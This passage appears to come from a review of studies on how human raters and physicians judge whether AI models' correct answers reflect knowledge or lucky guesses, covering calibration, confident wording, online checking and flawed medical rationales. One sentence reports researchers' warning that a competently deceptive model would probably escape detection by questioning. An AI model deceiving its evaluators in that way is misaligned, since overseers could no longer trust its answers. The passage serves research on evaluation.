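This could be a problem for researchers who let raters set the standard. Raters might say in advance that they would need to see ten correct answers to a question about drug doses before saying the model knows the answer, but only three to a question about films. Shown five correct answers to each question, the same raters might then give both the same label. Researchers who want a stricter standard for medical answers should probably write it into the instructions and check that raters apply it.

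*Are knowledge ascriptions sensitive to social context* proposes that stakes do matter in real life, but that the characters in these experiments are too "psychologically distant" for participants to care what happens to them. This would explain why the effect is missing when the evidence is fixed. The proposal needs an addition to explain why people respond to the stakes of equally fictional characters when asked about gathering evidence. People who rate AI answers are often distant in this sense too, because somebody else will take the drug.

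Asking about luck can reveal a bias that doesn't show up when asking about knowledge. Disher, Guerra and Haeffel (2021), in *Men have ability, women are lucky*, gave 420 US adults stories in which a man or a woman had knowledge, lacked it or was in a Gettier case. Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge to men and women but, as Fischer and colleagues summarise the experiment, more often described the women as knowing "by luck". Raters might likewise say that two AI systems know equally much but attribute more of one system's success to luck, so researchers interested in both judgements should ask about each.

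### Philosophers against everyone else

The clearest evidence that experts use "know" differently comes from Gettier cases. In one that Fischer and colleagues describe, Peter leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the watch and leaves an identical one in its place. Peter still believes there is a watch on the table, and he is right, but only because the burglar left one there.

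In *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020), Starmans and Friedman asked more than 1,500 academics in seven disciplines to judge when people have knowledge, and compared them with philosophers and laypeople. The other academics' judgments resembled the laypeople's. Both groups attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases, whereas the philosophers did not. Academic training in general therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. Training in philosophy might, or people who already judge Gettier cases as philosophers do may be more likely to enter the field.

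One reading of this result is that philosophers have their own concept of knowledge. Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020), a blog post, called the result amusing but not very surprising, and asked what work philosophers would be doing if their concept only matched the ordinary one. The other reading is that everyone has the same concept and some people apply it badly. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* (2020), a reply to the study, is closer to this view. It argues that the finding shows at most that philosophical reflection can go wrong, and that reflection can still clarify the shared concept.

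Cross-cultural work gives the reply some support. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all denied knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. People without philosophical training can therefore distinguish justified true belief from knowledge, as Gettier did. This is consistent with Starmans and Friedman, who found only that laypeople attribute knowledge in some Gettier cases. Results in this field, which Fischer and colleagues call "strikingly inconsistent", vary a lot from one story to another.

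Starmans and Friedman also found that the academics and laypeople became much less willing to attribute knowledge when reminded that error was possible. The reminder didn't change any facts about the person in the story. It may have drawn attention to something participants had overlooked, in which case some of their first answers were wrong by their own standards. Or it may have pushed them towards a standard so strict that hardly anyone would know anything. The experiment can't show whether their answers were better before or after the reminder.

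A more direct test would give both groups the same written definition. If they then agreed, their original disagreement was about the concept. If they still disagreed, at least one group was misapplying the definition or the groups had different beliefs about the facts. The survey by Fierro and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. The computer scientists preferred different definitions from the philosophers, but they may also have had a higher opinion of what language models can do, and the survey included too few of them to compare people who shared a definition.

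On present evidence, the disagreement over Gettier cases probably reflects a difference in concept, or in how strictly people apply it, more than a mistake. For a study of AI answers, it may not matter who is right about the English word. Suppose a model correctly names a town's mayor from an out-of-date page on a normally reliable site. The mayor lost office after the page appeared and has since won it back. The model knew the answer if the instructions define a known answer as one from a reliable source, but it was lucky if they require the evidence to still hold at the time of the answer. Once the instructions settle this, any rater, philosopher or not, who chooses the other label has made an error.

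### Attributing a mind to an AI system

Steve and Peter are people, and raters may apply different standards to a machine. Recent experiments on a related question have measured which mental capacities people think language models have. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate ChatGPT and various other beings. On a group of capacities labelled "Thinking", participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but not above adult humans. On "Experience", they rated it below everything except robots.

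People with such views are probably more willing than most of the surveyed philosophers to say that an AI system knows something. But the ratings are averages over broad capacities, so they don't show whether the same people would distinguish a known answer from a lucky one.

The two experiments that tried to change these attributions had different results. Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms, and this made no difference. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, a preregistered experiment from 2025, 470 people watched one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions affected people's answers about capacities such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. A video may be more persuasive than a news story,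 or calling something a companion may suggest more about its mind than a few human metaphors do.

If presentation can change what people believe about a model's mind, it could also change how they label its answers. Raters who have just used a friendly, talkative assistant might say "known" more readily than raters who see the same answers in a spreadsheet. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing all answers in the same plain format and asking about the grounds for an answer instead of the system's state of mind. A rater who thinks ChatGPT has no mind can still judge whether its argument supports its answer.

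## Novices and experts judging knowledge from wording

A rater who can't check an answer may still learn something from its wording. People judge each other this way, for example when deciding whether a stranger's directions sound reliable. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, tested how well such judgments work.

### Judging people by what they write

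In the first stage of the study, 100 "informants" each took multiple-choice quizzes on four subjects from a set of 30 that included biology and video games. They chose two subjects as their strongest, and the researchers assigned the other two at random. For each subject, the informants also described 12 pictures in a few words, giving any specific knowledge they had. In the second stage, 160 other people, the "evaluators", read two informants' descriptions of the same pictures and predicted which informant had scored higher on the quiz.

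The evaluators were right 65% of the time when they saw one description from each informant and 74% when they saw twelve, compared with 50% for guessing. They could not be expected to reach 100%, because a 30-question quiz measures knowledge only roughly. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers used informants' scores on half of the questions to predict who would do better on the other half. This worked 79% of the time, so a dozen short descriptions were almost as informative as 15 quiz answers.

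Evaluators relied on specific details that aren't visible in the picture, such as the name of the author it shows. This cue was sensible because informants who scored above 90% gave about three times as many such details per description as those who scored below 50% (1.68 against 0.55), although there was no clear sign that knowledgeable informants wrote more words.

About 14% of the details were false. One informant correctly recognised Stephen King but credited him with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. In a statistical model of the evaluators' choices, each extra true detail multiplied the odds that an evaluator would choose the informant who gave it by about 1.38. An extra false detail multiplied the odds by about 1.15 if the evaluator had scored 50% on the quiz, so less knowledgeable evaluators were in effect giving partial credit for mistakes. It had almost no effect if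 the evaluator had scored 90%. That was about right, since false details were almost unrelated to which informant had the higher score.

Expertise gave only a small advantage overall. The correlation between evaluators' quiz scores and their accuracy at judging informants was 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.37), which means knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Most details were true, so experts had few errors to catch, and their advantage could be larger where errors are common. The "experts" were members of the public with good quiz scores, not people trained in the subject. The study treated expertise as a matter of degree rather than comparing separate groups of novices and experts.

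The speakers in this study were people, and the cue they provided may not work for models. Informants who didn't recognise an actor couldn't easily supply his name, and the instructions told them to describe the picture in general terms. But a language model can write a detailed paragraph in support of a wrong answer. Bower and colleagues note that answers from AI search engines often sound informative but contain unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Their evaluators also judged how much a person knew about a whole subject, but somebody who knows a lot about basketball may still guess a particular answer.

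### Judging AI answers by their explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test with AI systems to see whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right.

The researchers used two sets of questions. The first came from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from it, and the researchers selected 350 questions for each model. The second set was 336 trivia questions, to which GPT-4o-mini gave short answers. All three models are older and much weaker than current ones.

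The researchers measured each model's confidence as a probability. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For a trivia question, they showed the model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They selected questions with a roughly even spread of confidence, so each set included many answers the model was unsure about. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM2 on 50% and GPT-4o-mini on 63%.

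In the first experiment, 122 US participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and ordinary explanation, but not the model's confidence. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. Those with multiple-choice questions then chose an answer themselves. Most participants had no expert knowledge of the subjects.

### Calibration error and AUC

The study used two measures of how good a set of confidence ratings is. One concerns calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, a researcher groups answers by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

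calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a rater gives 90% confidence to ten answers and 60% confidence to another ten, and six answers in each group are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0, which average to a calibration error of 0.15.

The other measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), measures discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a rater gives 0.9 and 0.7 to two correct answers, and 0.8 and 0.6 to two incorrect ones. The correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so AUC is 0.75. A perfect rater would score 1, and a rater who can't tell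 the difference would score 0.5 if ties count as half.

A rater can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI system came close to this, giving much the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. A rater who gives 20% to every right answer and 10% to every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but very poor calibration. Discrimination matters more for picking out individual bad answers, because a well-calibrated rater might only know how often the answers are right on average.

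### The gap between raters and models

The results are below, with calibration error first and AUC second in each cell.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.78 |
| Raters, ordinary explanations | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
| Raters, wording that fits the model's confidence | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

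The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but raters who read the ordinary explanations did little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the raters also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

The way the researchers selected questions may explain some of this overconfidence. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they chose from, but on only 63% of the ones participants saw. A participant with an accurate impression of the model's usual performance would therefore have been too confident. The selection can't explain the low AUC, since a general impression of the model applies equally to its right and wrong answers.

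Participants who thought they knew a subject did no better at judging answers about it than those who didn't. For GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.60 among participants who expected to answer more than half of similar questions correctly and 0.58 among the others, with no evidence of a real difference. The participants were laypeople rating their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show how trained experts would do, such as physicians who can check a diagnosis against their own knowledge of the disease.

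The participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions also suggest that they had little to rely on besides the model. They chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Length and confident wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 new participants answers in nine styles. Each style combined one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long versions, 34 for the short ones and nine for those without an explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers assigned the styles without regard to the model's real confidence.

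More confident wording and longer explanations both raised participants' ratings. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference. A long explanation could contain errors for a reader to notice, so this suggests that participants were responding more to its length than to its content. Raters with more relevant knowledge might find the same text more useful.

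Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the reasons it gives, which makes the effect of wording harder to isolate. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote in its long explanation that the carts might be moving in different directions, and it ended its short explanation by naming a different option as correct. Participants had good reason to doubt such explanations regardless of their tone. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they give no reasons.

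Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, separated tone from content more carefully. They took AI reasoning about moral questions with images, planted errors in some of the texts, and varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 online workers then read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| What the reasoning contained | Share of participants who reported an error |
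|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% |
| A missing premise or step | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

A confident tone cut the odds that participants reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. For example, if 60% of readers would report an error in a neutral text, about 48% would report one in a confident text. Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the model's verdict or trusted the system.

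This estimate also includes texts without planted errors, where confident wording may have prevented some false alarms. The wording could have made people less willing to object to anything without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound. In a study of lucky guesses, clearer instructions might correct that reluctance, but they could not help raters who are unable to tell the difference.

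The low figure for missing steps is more worrying, because a model that guesses may well give an explanation without the one step that would justify its answer, and most of these readers didn't notice such gaps. Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a hard case because such questions often have no agreed answer to check against. People may find more of the gaps in a physics solution.

Explanations can also make people surer of their own judgements without making those judgements much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style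 of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

Models also hedge in their reasoning traces, where they often stop to question a step. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, while most others said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident. Neither reaction is clearly right, because a self-check may show that the model is unsure, but it may also have caught a mistake and left the final answer better supported.

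### Disagreement about what a hedge means

Raters who pay attention to hedges may disagree about what they mean. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three people per language sort GPT-4o's expressions of certainty into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure"), without considering whether the answers were right. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed on which expressions were weak but often disagreed about whether one was moderate or strong.

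People can also read the same phrase as more certain in one language than in another. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Bilingual people deciding whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look it up were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they had learned that Japanese speakers often hedge out of convention. If a study pools raters across languages, their disagreement about whether an answer was guessed could therefore come from different speech habits.

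GPT-4o's wording was a weak guide to its accuracy. Across the five languages, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 19% to 24% of all its answers to the same questions, depending on the language. Each of the two Llama models in the study was about as accurate when its wording was weak as when it was moderate or strong.

Rathi and colleagues had to prompt the models to include these expressions, since models rarely produce them unprompted. They cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge can have the same effect as claiming to be certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether confidence was stated or only implied. It attributed the models' overconfidence to training on human preferences, after finding that the people who supply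 those preferences are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. If so, raters' preference for confident answers helped produce the wording that misleads other raters.

Another cause, Steyvers and colleagues suggest, is that a model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is text that supports it. The explanation therefore tends to sound assured even when another option was almost as probable.

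### Wording that fits the model's confidence

The last row of the table of calibration errors and AUCs gives the results when wording matched the model's confidence. No participant used a system that worked this way. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of answers worded as "not sure" when confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher.

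Both measures improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. But when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the results were still better than with ordinary explanations, with an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the exercise with 81 more participants and explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less confident.

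Under this scheme, raters could tell from the wording roughly how confident the model was, and they trusted that confidence without becoming better judges of reasoning. A rater who relied only on the wording could hardly do better than the model's own confidence, which had an AUC of at most 0.78. Participants' own answers didn't improve either, because a person can learn that an answer is doubtful without learning which option is right.

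The scheme also depends on how accurate the measure of confidence is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed earlier results and found that AUC for models' confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper illustrates this limitation with a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers.

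*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer, and less well calibrated, when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model to assess it.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words or numbers predicted whether they would decline to answer better than it predicted whether they were right. Scores derived from the models' output probabilities predicted the two about equally well. On one test, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for 98.6% of its answers. A rater who takes "I'm sure" as a sign of knowledge may only be detecting that the model has settled on an answer.

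More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word. Showing uncertainty for each word made participants more likely to agree with the AI, and showing it for each step made them less likely to check the answer against outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were so hard. People may also treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

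### Checking answers online

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking things up helps raters who don't know the subject. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, knowing that the system was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities.

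GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Participants' confidence in both right and wrong answers rose after they did their research, but it rose less for the wrong ones. About half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the rest.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of the final answer whenever they confirmed any claim in the argument for it. For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4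 also explained that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". A participant could confirm that in a dictionary and feel reassured, but both options begin with those words, so the check gives no reason to prefer either.

Another explanation is that easily found sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. People would then have moved towards the wrong option without any bias in favour of the AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show different participants opposite answers to the same question and see whether their research led them in opposite directions. The study didn't do this. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers, and they averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, but with so few people this may be chance.

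The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Questioning the system may work better than searching for support. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. Overall they did worse than the model alone (71% against 75%), but in 72 conversations they reached the right answer after the model had initially got it wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Such questioning, like repeated attempts at one question, can expose guessing but not a consistent mistake. The researchers warn that a competently deceptive model would probably avoid detection too.

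### Whether an answer is right and whether the system knew it

Participants in these three studies did not judge whether an answer was a guess. Bower and colleagues asked who would score higher on a quiz, Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be right, and Recchia and colleagues asked which of two options was correct. A rater could answer the last two questions perfectly and still be unable to recognise a lucky guess. Suppose an expert knows the answer to every trivia question and so rates all of a model's right answers 100% and all its wrong ones 0%. The expert's AUC is 1, but the ratings contain no information about which right answers the model knew.

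The studies are still relevant because non-experts who can't check an answer have to use the same cues to judge whether it is right and whether the system knew it. If confident wording and length persuade people that an answer is right, they will probably also persuade them that the system knew it. If the answer was a lucky guess, nothing later corrects that impression.

It is uncertain how far the results hold for current models, because even the newer experiments mostly used old systems. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in 2026, and Park and colleagues began with reasoning from GPT-4V. Better models could reduce raters' overconfidence even if raters read no more carefully. A rater who is 85% confident in every answer has a calibration error of 0.30 with a model that is right 55% of the time, and zero with one that is right 85% of the time. The rater's AUC is 0.5 in both cases,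 so they are no better at finding the answers that need checking with the better model.

Data from both earlier studies could support a more direct test. Bower and colleagues' informants rated their confidence in each quiz answer on a scale that started at 25%, labelled "Guessing", but the researchers didn't analyse these ratings. A follow-up could show evaluators an informant's correct answer with a short explanation, and ask whether the informant had marked the answer as a guess. Self-reports are imperfect, as Radford's case of Albert shows, but the evaluators' verdicts could be checked against them.

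For AI systems, a researcher could use Steyvers and colleagues' public data to compare correct answers to which the model gave a high probability with correct answers to which it gave a low one. On a question with four options, a model that gives 30% to the right one and slightly less to each of the others is close to guessing. AUC would be the chance that raters had more confidence in a high-probability answer than in a near guess. This comparison would still miss some lucky guesses, because a model can give a right answer a high probability by mistake, as it might with the eigenvalues.

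## Physicians checking the reasons behind correct diagnoses

People who can't check an AI system's answer rely mostly on its wording. A physician can also compare what a model writes about a scan or a rash with the image itself. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, had physicians do this for GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. The model is now obsolete, but the study reports how often experts found fault with the reasons for correct answers, which several later studies leave out.

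### How the physicians rated GPT-4V

The researchers used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, an online quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has one or more medical images and five possible answers. They prompted GPT-4V to write a rationale in three sections: a description of the image, the medical knowledge relevant to the question, and step-by-step reasoning leading to an answer.

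Nine physicians, one for each specialty, each began by answering 13 to 34 questions themselves. They then read GPT-4V's responses alongside the journal's official answers and explanations, and gave each section of the rationale one of three labels. They judged whether the rationale was sound rather than whether the model knew the answer.

| Section | Correct | Partially Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
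| Image comprehension | Identifies all the key visual elements | Misses minor details or has minor inaccuracies | Misses key elements, misinterprets the image or describes things that aren't there |
| Recall of medical knowledge | Recalls and applies the relevant knowledge accurately | Has minor errors or omissions | Leaves out the relevant knowledge or applies false information |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Supports each step with the image, medical knowledge and clinical reasoning | Reaches the conclusion but skips steps, makes unsupported assumptions or has minor logical flaws | Is severely flawed and leads to a wrong conclusion |

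The reasoning labels don't fit the clearest kind of lucky guess, a correct diagnosis supported by a terrible argument. The argument can't be "Incorrect" if that label requires a wrong conclusion, but its flaws are too serious for "Partially Correct". A physician who followed the definitions literally might have given it the same label as a good argument with a missing step.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without outside help, a difference from GPT-4V that was not statistically significant, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a rationale that was flawed in at least one section.

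| Flawed section | Share of right answers | Number out of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Image comprehension | 27.2% | 46 |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| At least one section | 35.5% | 60 |

Some rationales had flaws in more than one section, so the first three counts add up to more than 60. In 14 cases the physicians accepted the image description but faulted the knowledge or the reasoning.

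The paper doesn't state whether "flawed" includes "Partially Correct", but it probably does, because one of its examples of a flaw is an argument that was merely incomplete. If so, the 35.5% includes minor omissions and could be far higher than the share of lucky guesses, since most of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found behind right answers in physics were harmless.

The figure also has no human baseline. Jin and colleagues didn't rate the physicians' own rationales, though they plan to, so nobody knows how many flaws physicians' reasons for correct diagnoses would have had under the same rules.

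### Whether a flaw shows that the model guessed

In Question 12, GPT-4V wrote that there were three CT images when there were only two. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-4V's final answer was right. If it was, and the diagnosis rested on something visible in the two real scans, the miscount would not be a sign of guessing, because correcting it would leave the argument intact. But if the decisive finding came from the nonexistent scan, the correct answer would be a lucky guess with no support. The physicians' label for image comprehension would be "incorrect" in both cases, because it covers any description of something that isn't there.

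Question 21 is easier to classify. GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and gave several pieces of evidence for it, but failed to recognise that two skin lesions shown at different angles had the same cause. The other evidence supported the diagnosis, so it was probably not a guess.

Jin and colleagues use the word "guessing" about Question 95. The patient's pupils constricted when the eyes focused on something close but reacted poorly to light, a sign called light-near dissociation. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, which has the same sign but a very different cause. If its argument had ruled out the other three options, a random choice between the remaining two would be right half the time. The model would then have known more than someone guessing blindly, but not enough to know the answer.

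The model may instead have left out a reason it could have given, because the prompt ended with an instruction to be concise. A physician could have checked by asking why the diagnosis wasn't Argyll Robertson pupil, but the study used a single response to each question. "Guessing" also suggests a state of mind that the text may not reveal. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an error analysis of the model DeepSeek R1, acknowledges that it is speculative to explain a model's mistakes by the mechanisms behind human ones.

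### Agreement between two physicians

The main results are based on one physician's judgement of each question. To see how much that matters, Jin and colleagues had a second physician rate the 34 questions in general internal medicine. Agreement between the two physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for recall of knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. These values are imprecise because there were so few cases.

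Agreement was lowest for image comprehension, where the physicians also found most of the flaws, so the 27.2% figure might have been quite different with other raters. Kappa doesn't indicate whether the figure would have been higher or lower, because its value doesn't reveal whether one physician was stricter or each found flaws that the other missed. The 34 questions also include some that GPT-4V got wrong, and physicians might agree less about the rationales for its right answers alone, where the flaws are likely to be subtler.

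The official explanation may have raised agreement by giving both physicians the same list of things to look for. It could also have made them mark down a sound rationale that used different reasoning.

### Whether better diagnosticians find more flaws

Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's right answers. Across the nine specialties, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.92, where 1 would mean they ranked the physicians identically. One physician found no flaws in any right answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that physicians who are better at answering the questions may also be better at finding flawed rationales.

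This is plausible, since a physician who can't tell two conditions apart may not notice when a model confuses them. If it's true, the less accurate physicians probably missed some flaws, and the true share of flawed rationales is higher than 35.5%. It would also mean that a medical degree isn't enough to make someone a good rater, even when they have the official explanation.

Nine specialties are too few to establish this. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.99. The rankings are also uncertain, because two specialties had only 13 questions each, so one more correct answer in either would raise a physician's score there by almost 8 percentage points.

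The main problem is that every physician rated different questions. Adding specialties would narrow the interval but would not fix this. Dermatology and cardiology use different kinds of images, and GPT-4V may have made more mistakes in the specialties whose physicians scored well. The correlation could also arise if the physicians who took more care over the quiz also read the rationales more closely. Several physicians in each specialty would have to rate the same responses to separate these explanations.

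### Comparing GPT-4V's reasons with an expert's

*Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4V's explanations with physicians' explanations, a human baseline that Jin and colleagues lacked. The study used 150 questions with images from AMBOSS, a question bank that students use to prepare for the US medical licensing examination and that includes the physicians' explanations. For each question, a doctor with 35 years of experience, a nurse and a medical student chose the better explanation or called it a tie. They didn't know which explanation was GPT-4V's or whether GPT-4V's answer was right.

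| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert's explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4V was right, raters judged its explanation at least as good as the expert's in 80% of cases. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, because the raters were comparing explanations rather than looking for every flaw, and an explanation with a small mistake can still tie with an expert's. When GPT-4V was wrong, raters overwhelmingly preferred the expert's explanation. That result is weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations, because the two supported different answers and a rater who knew the right one could choose on that basis.

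Yang and colleagues counted types of error only in the explanations of wrong answers, so their study gives no rate of flawed reasoning among right ones. But the raters judged for all answers whether the explanation contained an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the model's choice. The explanations for 80 of the 95 right answers did. The other 15 answers weren't necessarily guesses, because the text of a question can be enough to answer it. The text-only version of GPT-4 correctly answered about 65% of the image questions in a sample licensing exam.

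This rating may not catch lucky guesses. The raters also found a supporting interpretation in 51 of the 55 explanations for wrong answers, although 42 of the 55 misunderstood the image. At least 38 explanations therefore had both, so a false description could pass as long as it fitted the chosen answer. A right answer based on an invented finding could have passed in the same way.

The student agreed with the doctor on 95% of ratings and the nurse agreed on 86%, but these figures aren't corrected for chance.

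### Separate ratings of answers and reasons in newer models

Radiologists in Japan have since rated much stronger models on questions from the country's diagnostic radiology board examination. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists gave each response a single score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, including the image interpretation and the explanation. The weighted kappa between them was 0.855. You can't identify a lucky guess from a single score, though, because a right answer with a bad explanation may get the same middling score as a wrong answer with a good one.

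A follow-up with some of the same researchers, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), split the score into two ratings. "Findings" covered only the model's description of the images, and "Overall" also covered the reasoning and the answer. Two radiologists rated the responses to 94 questions without knowing which model had written them.

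Miki and colleagues don't report the Findings ratings separately for right answers, but at least 15 of GPT-5.1's right answers must have had poor Findings ratings (an average of 2.5 or below). GPT-5.1 had 34 responses with poor Findings ratings and only 19 wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers | Responses with poor findings | Minimum number of right answers with poor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
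| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 got the same number of diagnoses right, but the radiologists were less satisfied with GPT-5.1's descriptions of the images. Some of its low ratings were for answers that didn't describe the images at all, which is weaker evidence of guessing than describing them falsely. Miki and colleagues think a different prompt might fix the omission.

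In one question, two models gave the right answer with a poor description. The question concerned a pregnant woman whose ovarian cyst looked malignant because of a lump on its wall. All the models correctly chose a benign diagnosis, endometriotic cyst, while two of five newly qualified radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the lump. Gemini 3 Pro did, and explained that it was probably harmless given its smooth edge, its appearance on another scan and the pregnancy. The other two may have been right only because they didn't notice the lump. That would make their answers at least partly lucky, since a model that overlooked the lump would presumably have given the same answer if it had been malignant.

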